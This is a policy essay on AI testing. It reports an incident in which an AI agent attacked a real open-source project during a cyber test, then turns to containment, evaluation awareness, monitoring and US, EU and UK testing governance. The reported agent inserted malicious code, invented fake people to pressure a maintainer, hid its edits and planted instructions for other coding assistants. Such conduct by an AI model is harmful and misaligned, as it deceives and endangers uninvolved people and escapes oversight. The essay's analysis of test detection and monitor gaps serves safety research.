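In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It invented several people and used these fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages to real people and planted instructions intended for other people's AI coding assistants. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge,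 and later agents found and used what it had left.

The maintainer refused the code. An outsider, whom SC Media identifies as 24-year-old Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent used another false account to try to discredit Demir.

The institute discovered the misconduct on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The misconduct had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute has found no real-world harm from it, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

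No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's systems. In March, UK AISI had published a benchmark of how well agents can escape from sandboxes, and in early July it had published a study on using AI models to find faults in its research platform. Checks like these are meant to find accidental weaknesses, but staff had opened the internet connection on purpose. They had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and the institute says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

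Faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task, but in others the agent had the information it needed and still went beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed these instructions.

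### Whether the model knew that people were real

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tried to find out whether better information would have stopped the model.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the test. They then let the model continue while another AI model simulated responses from the outside world, so nothing reached the internet.

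When the summary contained about four of these statements, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, if asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 trials.

Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were poor. It inferred that the maintainer was a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. It also sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that allowed the model to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for completing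 tasks whether or not their reasoning was sound, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers created 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. They measured how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code |
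|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The low rates are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was that an attack would be impractical, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way might attack. Opus 4.8 used up its memory before the end of 153 of its 200 runs, which may have lowered its rate. The researchers also used Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, including its own, so a blind spot in Opus 5 could have affected every row.

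### When the model recognises a test

The newest Anthropic models performed best in these simulations, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model with this ability may behave well during a test but differently in real use.

AI systems can learn a surprising amount from their test environments. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that, despite its precautions, an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

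In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs. Later Anthropic models did so far more often, so they may have learned to behave better or become better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two explanations. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which one accounts for the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

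This can weaken a clean result considerably. By the earlier rule of thumb, 300 independent runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. But if Heron recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, only about 30 of those runs are evidence of its conduct outside tests, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. Making the test harder to recognise would help much more than adding runs of the same kind.

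Staff can't solve this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions that it might be in a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45 per cent of the time, though it had raised the idea unprompted in 2 per cent of runs. The question may have prompted the idea, but a model that writes nothing about being tested may still be able to detect the test.

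Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that concludes everything around it is fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent in the table is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol stated this in 24 per cent of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. Mythos 5 had said in July that real people were simulated, and OpenAI has found that its models sometimes reason about being in a simulation during real work inside the company.

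METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's methods would also catch more serious tendencies. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out, and that ruling it out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

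### Containing the tests

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October 2026 it was able to resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff had tightened control of internet access, added monitoring during runs, and reassessed how they design tests and test environments.

Under the new policy, staff have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A test of Heron might need the internet only to download tools, in which case staff could copy the tools into the sandbox and close the connection. If a test does need a connection, they could limit it to a few approved addresses. The approval should expire when a new model arrives, because in July the institute relied on a judgment it had made about weaker models.

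Monitoring during the run could have stopped the agents on 25 July. The alert that did expose them came from general security monitoring of network traffic. A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning may be easier to mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar incident in which Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A platform should therefore monitor an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning.

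Staff also need to check that each task has a solution within the rules. They can have a person or a simple program complete it by the intended route, using the instructions and tools the agent will get, and repeat the check whenever the set-up changes. An impossible task produces a meaningless score, and both of UK AISI's incidents suggest that it can also lead an agent to try forbidden routes.

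Clear instructions are easy to give, and in the experiment with Mythos 5, an order not to attack reduced the number of runs in which the model continued its attack from 25 of 25 to 3 of 25. But no platform could accept that rate if the targets were real people. UK AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

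If containment fails, the people affected need to know, because they never agreed to take part and may have to deal with malicious code or false messages. UK AISI told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. The Record notes that this incident and others like it have raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. The operators of a permanent platform should settle these questions before its first test, including whom staff will call, how soon, and who will pay for any damage.

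### Realistic tests and sealed ones

Every restriction makes a test less like real criminal use. Attackers have the internet, so an agent tested without it may score lower than it would if a criminal were using it. Building a convincing substitute is difficult, as GPT-6 Astra's 89 per cent shows. Models also keep becoming too capable for the simulations. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range UK AISI had built. Testers will want larger and more realistic ranges, which will be harder to contain.

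The conflict is easier to manage when a test measures what a model can do. If Heron breaks into a simulated server, it has shown the ability whether or not it detects that the server is simulated. Staff can seal the sandbox with a modest loss of realism, though a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly.

A sealed test environment may give misleading results about whether a model will respect its limits, because the model may behave differently if it thinks nobody can get hurt. Giving the model internet access during the test would put outsiders at risk without their consent. Records of agents doing ordinary work are better evidence, because the setting is real and the model has its usual restrictions. Developers hold most of these records, so a platform would have to negotiate access. The records also become available only after people have begun to use the model, even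 if only inside the company.

### One platform or many testers

A permanent platform would run the most capable models with their safeguards off all year round. If Mythos 5 continued to take unsanctioned actions at its July rate under the same conditions, ten runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one. A bad default setting would also affect every test on the platform. UK AISI's agents could build on one another's work partly because so many were attempting the same challenge. Running thousands of agents at once would create more opportunities for this, unless staff kept the runs apart.

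Spreading the work among private testers has not kept it safe either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet.

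One of those cases dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant set. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. UK AISI discovered its incident after about three days and contained it within an hour. It has since scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

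The comparison favours a public platform, though it rests on a handful of cases. UK AISI had a security team watching its network, help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre afterwards, and the authority to stop its own tests at once. Few small testers could afford this protection. But UK AISI was also lucky. The alert came from one agent's use of Tor, and staff found the other runs only when they went back to look. Misconduct that was harder to detect might have continued much longer.

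A platform would manage the danger better only if it used these advantages before an accident. UK AISI said after the incident that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. A permanent facility should have outsiders inspect its containment before the riskiest tests begin, and should give someone outside the testing team the power to stop a run. It should also share its containment software and incident reports with other testers, because developers would still test their own models and anyone can test an open-weight one.

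## Who controls the tests and who sees the results

A government can test a closed model before its release only if the developer consents or a law requires the developer to allow it. The government must then decide who may read the findings. In 2026 the United States settled both matters with an executive order and rules it has refused to publish. The European Union has addressed them in law, while Britain still relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The laws and orders are public, but much of what is known about officials' private decisions comes from unnamed sources.

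### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It sets up tests for only one danger, the ability to attack computer systems. A model that could help someone engineer a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside these tests.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create, among other things, a "classified benchmarking process". This process consists of secret tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

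The other was a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. A power company, for example, could use the model to find and fix security flaws in its own systems before criminals have a model as capable.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to the trusted partners. That could be much earlier than the public release, which press reports often give as the end. If Heron's developer supplied a few power companies on 1 March and everyone else on 1 May, the government's head start would be over by 1 March. Some people in the industry had wanted to cut the 90 days in the abandoned draft to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm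 BGR.

The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers nevertheless can't opt out of the NSA's assessments. This is true of models already on the market, because the NSA can download an open-weight model or pay for a closed one like any other customer. But the NSA can't test an unreleased closed model unless the developer hands it over.

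The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. The briefing also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give hackers a target.

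### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI had tested unreleased models before the AI cybersecurity order, although *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials felt the order gave CAISI's work to a new group.

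A week after the signing, the Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on computer security. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

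On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the letter. Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. He noted that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He saw no need to choose between CAISI and the NSA, and he asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which leaves room for some secrecy.

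The pause can't have been complete, because CAISI published reviews of three Chinese models between mid-July and mid-September. But in November, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Both accounts could be right if the pause applied mainly to American models, or if publication stopped again after September. In the first case, buyers could read official criticism of Chinese products but would see American ones only as comparisons.

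### The unpublished framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, though the official who confirmed this gave no details. The White House planned to share it only with participating companies, according to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Other developers couldn't find out what the government would expect of them if they joined, and allied governments didn't know what the framework contained either. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then asked for its release, as Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

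Protect Democracy, a non-profit that challenges what it sees as presidential overreach, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed in the federal district court in Washington, names two White House offices, a Commerce Department bureau and the Treasury as defendants. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen wants rigorous testing of advanced models, but argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. The claim about releases goes further than the order, which disclaims any licensing power, but outsiders can't check how the process works in practice without the framework.

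On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a little-known website, summarises the list, which covers 60 pages:

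- The framework itself takes up seven pages and is dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the record that the government says covers its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which trusted partners had clearance to use a covered model before its release.

The first of the 28 messages dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework, so the government was clearing partners before it had finished writing the rules. The messages support part of Allen's complaint because they show that the government has a say in which customers get early access.

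The government says releasing the records could gravely damage national security. It also says that it drew up the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists, and that the law protects advice to the president. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of early November.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the partner lists, because a spy seeking an unreleased hacking model could use them to see which firms have a copy and target the one with the weakest defences. The case is weaker for the framework, which may well contain a threshold or other technical details that should stay secret, but presumably also explains what a developer has to hand over and what the government promises in return. Publishing that explanation would not help anyone break into a computer. The government says it can't separate out a releasable portion of any of the 30 records.

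### CAISSI's move towards the White House

By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

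If these reports are right, Cairncross helped stop the centre's publications in June and will now supervise some of its leaders. His office also wrote the letter refusing to release the framework.

The Associated Press report in November, which relied on two former officials, described a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre would have struggled to resist. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

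Critics told the agency that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. No altered finding has come to light, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one while the centre isn't publishing.

### Auditors chosen by the companies

The administration has also asked companies to check themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they accepted in early December. By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards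 for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish what the auditors find. The companies also choose the auditors, who have a reason to go easy on clients they hope to keep. An audit can't replace a platform that attacks the model itself, but it could still be useful because an auditor inside the company can check whether staff follow the company's safety rules, which a government tester outside can't see.

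Some states are trying to add an independent check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach, under which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies have powers to verify their claims. The approach has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. In November, New York launched an AI research centre with a remit to test advanced systems independently, though this doesn't guarantee it access to closed models (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*).

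### What Brussels can demand and London must ask for

In the European Union, a developer can't simply decline testing. Article 92 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. The Commission may do this to check whether the developer is obeying the law when documents haven't settled the question, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by raising an alert.

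The Commission can demand access to a model through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must state the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline in its request. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

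These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a day after the American framework was due. It is unclear whether the Commission has used them to evaluate a model yet. They are of limited use for testing release candidates, because the Act has no equivalent of the 30-day window and doesn't make release depend on the Commission's approval. Heron's developer could launch it in Europe before the Commission had requested access.

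The Commission needs tests before it can make much use of its power to evaluate models, so it has divided contracts worth about 9 million euros into six lots. Five cover particular dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider damage to society. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. The resulting evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. The total is roughly what CAISSI gets in a year, so the Commission will probably have to concentrate on a few models or share work with other testers.

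UK AISI is well funded but can't force developers to take part in testing or to provide a version of a model without safeguards. Developers give it access by agreement, often before a model's release. Relying on agreement has brought unusually close cooperation, including joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse.

UK AISI is part of a government department, so ministers could in principle stop its reports, as the White House stopped CAISI's. But it has published scores for named American models and a detailed account of its own failure to contain agents in July. An institute under tight political control would probably have found that account hard to publish.

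### Publication and the people it helps

The Associated Press report compares AI testing with car safety, where federal staff crash new cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. Buyers can then avoid dangerous cars, and manufacturers have a reason to improve them. Similarly, if a hospital reads that a new model can take over weakly defended networks, it can fix its own network sooner.

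Unlike crash-test scores, the results of these tests could help someone do harm. A ranking of models by hacking ability could help a criminal pick the most capable one, and a detailed description of a successful attack could help the criminal repeat it.

The effect of keeping test scores secret depends on whether the model is already available. Once people can download a model, criminals can test it cheaply themselves. Publishing the scores would save them very little trouble, while secrecy would deprive a small firm with no testers of its own of its only warning. Secrecy about an unreleased model harms the public less because most people can't yet use the model, and publication could encourage someone to steal it.

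On the day a model is released, a platform could therefore publish its scores, the test date and the kinds of danger covered, but hold back working attacks until the developer or the affected software company has fixed the flaw. Officials might object that even a score reveals their threshold, which could tell a foreign government what the NSA regards as dangerous, but a score would be much less useful to an attacker than the attack itself. If the threshold is sensitive, the platform could publish scores from a separate set of tests and keep the classified ones for official decisions.

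### One agency as author and judge

Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. This arrangement is fast because the NSA doesn't have to wait for another agency to approve a test. If its staff discover a new kind of attack on Monday, they could have a test for it by the end of the week. Few other organisations know as much about real attacks as the NSA does.

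Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Suppose the threshold is a 40 per cent success rate and the scoring software wrongly rejects one valid attack in ten. If Heron's true rate were about 42 per cent, it would score 38 and not be designated, and the government would have no reason under the framework to ask for early access.

The NSA may not be a neutral judge either. In a memorandum three days after the order, the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants to use a model in its own operations may see the model's hacking ability as useful as well as dangerous.

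*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes putting an independent assessor between the developers and the agencies that make the decisions. The candidates are federally funded research and development centres, outside laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The proposal follows the federal procedure for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors check the services and government officials decide whether to approve them. Heron's developer would deal with one of these centres, and the centre would report to officials with security clearance, who would make the final decision.

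The centres have two advantages over private auditors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. They also have secure buildings and staff who have worked on cybersecurity and AI projects.

The Federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. Those contracts would save months of negotiation, but they wouldn't extend the 30 days. If the centre needed ten days to set up Heron and check its own results, only 20 would remain for testing. The centres would also have to compete with AI companies for skilled staff.

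A more basic limitation is that the Defense Department pays for the centres and the NSA is part of the same department. An outside laboratory would have a good chance of finding the faulty scoring software in the example, but it would be less able to resist a minister or general who wanted a particular answer. To resist that pressure, the assessor would need a different protection, such as a duty to send its findings to Congress as well as to the agency.

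The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order gives none. This would take little effort and make access fairer. A bank with early access to a powerful model can repair its systems weeks before its rivals, and a rival that the government turned down would currently have no published standard to appeal to.

### Asking and requiring

Developers who cooperate voluntarily can give testers a version of the model without safeguards, explain which instructions bring out its best performance, and lend engineers when something breaks. A developer acting under a legal order can provide a working API and nothing else, and the testers might then underestimate the model. Legal orders may also lead companies to delay releasing their models in the country that issues them.

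Under voluntary access, a developer can leave when testing matters most, for example when its new model is dangerous and a competitor is about to release one. Rivals that stay in the scheme are then the only ones delayed. The Congressional Research Service points out that earlier American agreements didn't include all the leading companies. Proposed legislation in Congress would require evaluation of certain models before release.

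The American scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Gizmodo reports that earlier in 2026 the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Developers who remember both episodes may feel obliged to accept a review without the protections that a law would give them, such as the written reasons and fixed deadline that European developers are entitled to.

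A sensible law would require a basic level of access to the most capable models, limit what officials could do with that access, and keep closer cooperation voluntary. Every major developer would face the same minimum test, and a company that wanted the kind of help UK AISI gives could still offer more access. Such a law would be harder to write than a voluntary framework because it would have to define which models count and keep that definition up to date, a job the June order left to the NSA.

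### When a test looks like approval

People can mistake even an accurate test for a general endorsement of a model. Heron's developer could truthfully advertise that the US government had reviewed the model before release. A customer might conclude that Heron gives safe medical advice, although the review lasted a month at most and covered only hacking. The developer might also cite the review in court if sued over harm that the testers had never looked for.

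Buyers could also mistake taking part in NIST's face recognition tests for doing well in them, but NIST publishes each algorithm's error rates, so a careful buyer can check. A buyer who learns that Heron went through a classified review can't look up its results.

A platform would do better to let developers mention a test in advertising only alongside a public summary of its date, scope and scores than to forbid any mention, since customers would probably hear about the test anyway. Officials would have to follow the same rule, because they can exaggerate too.
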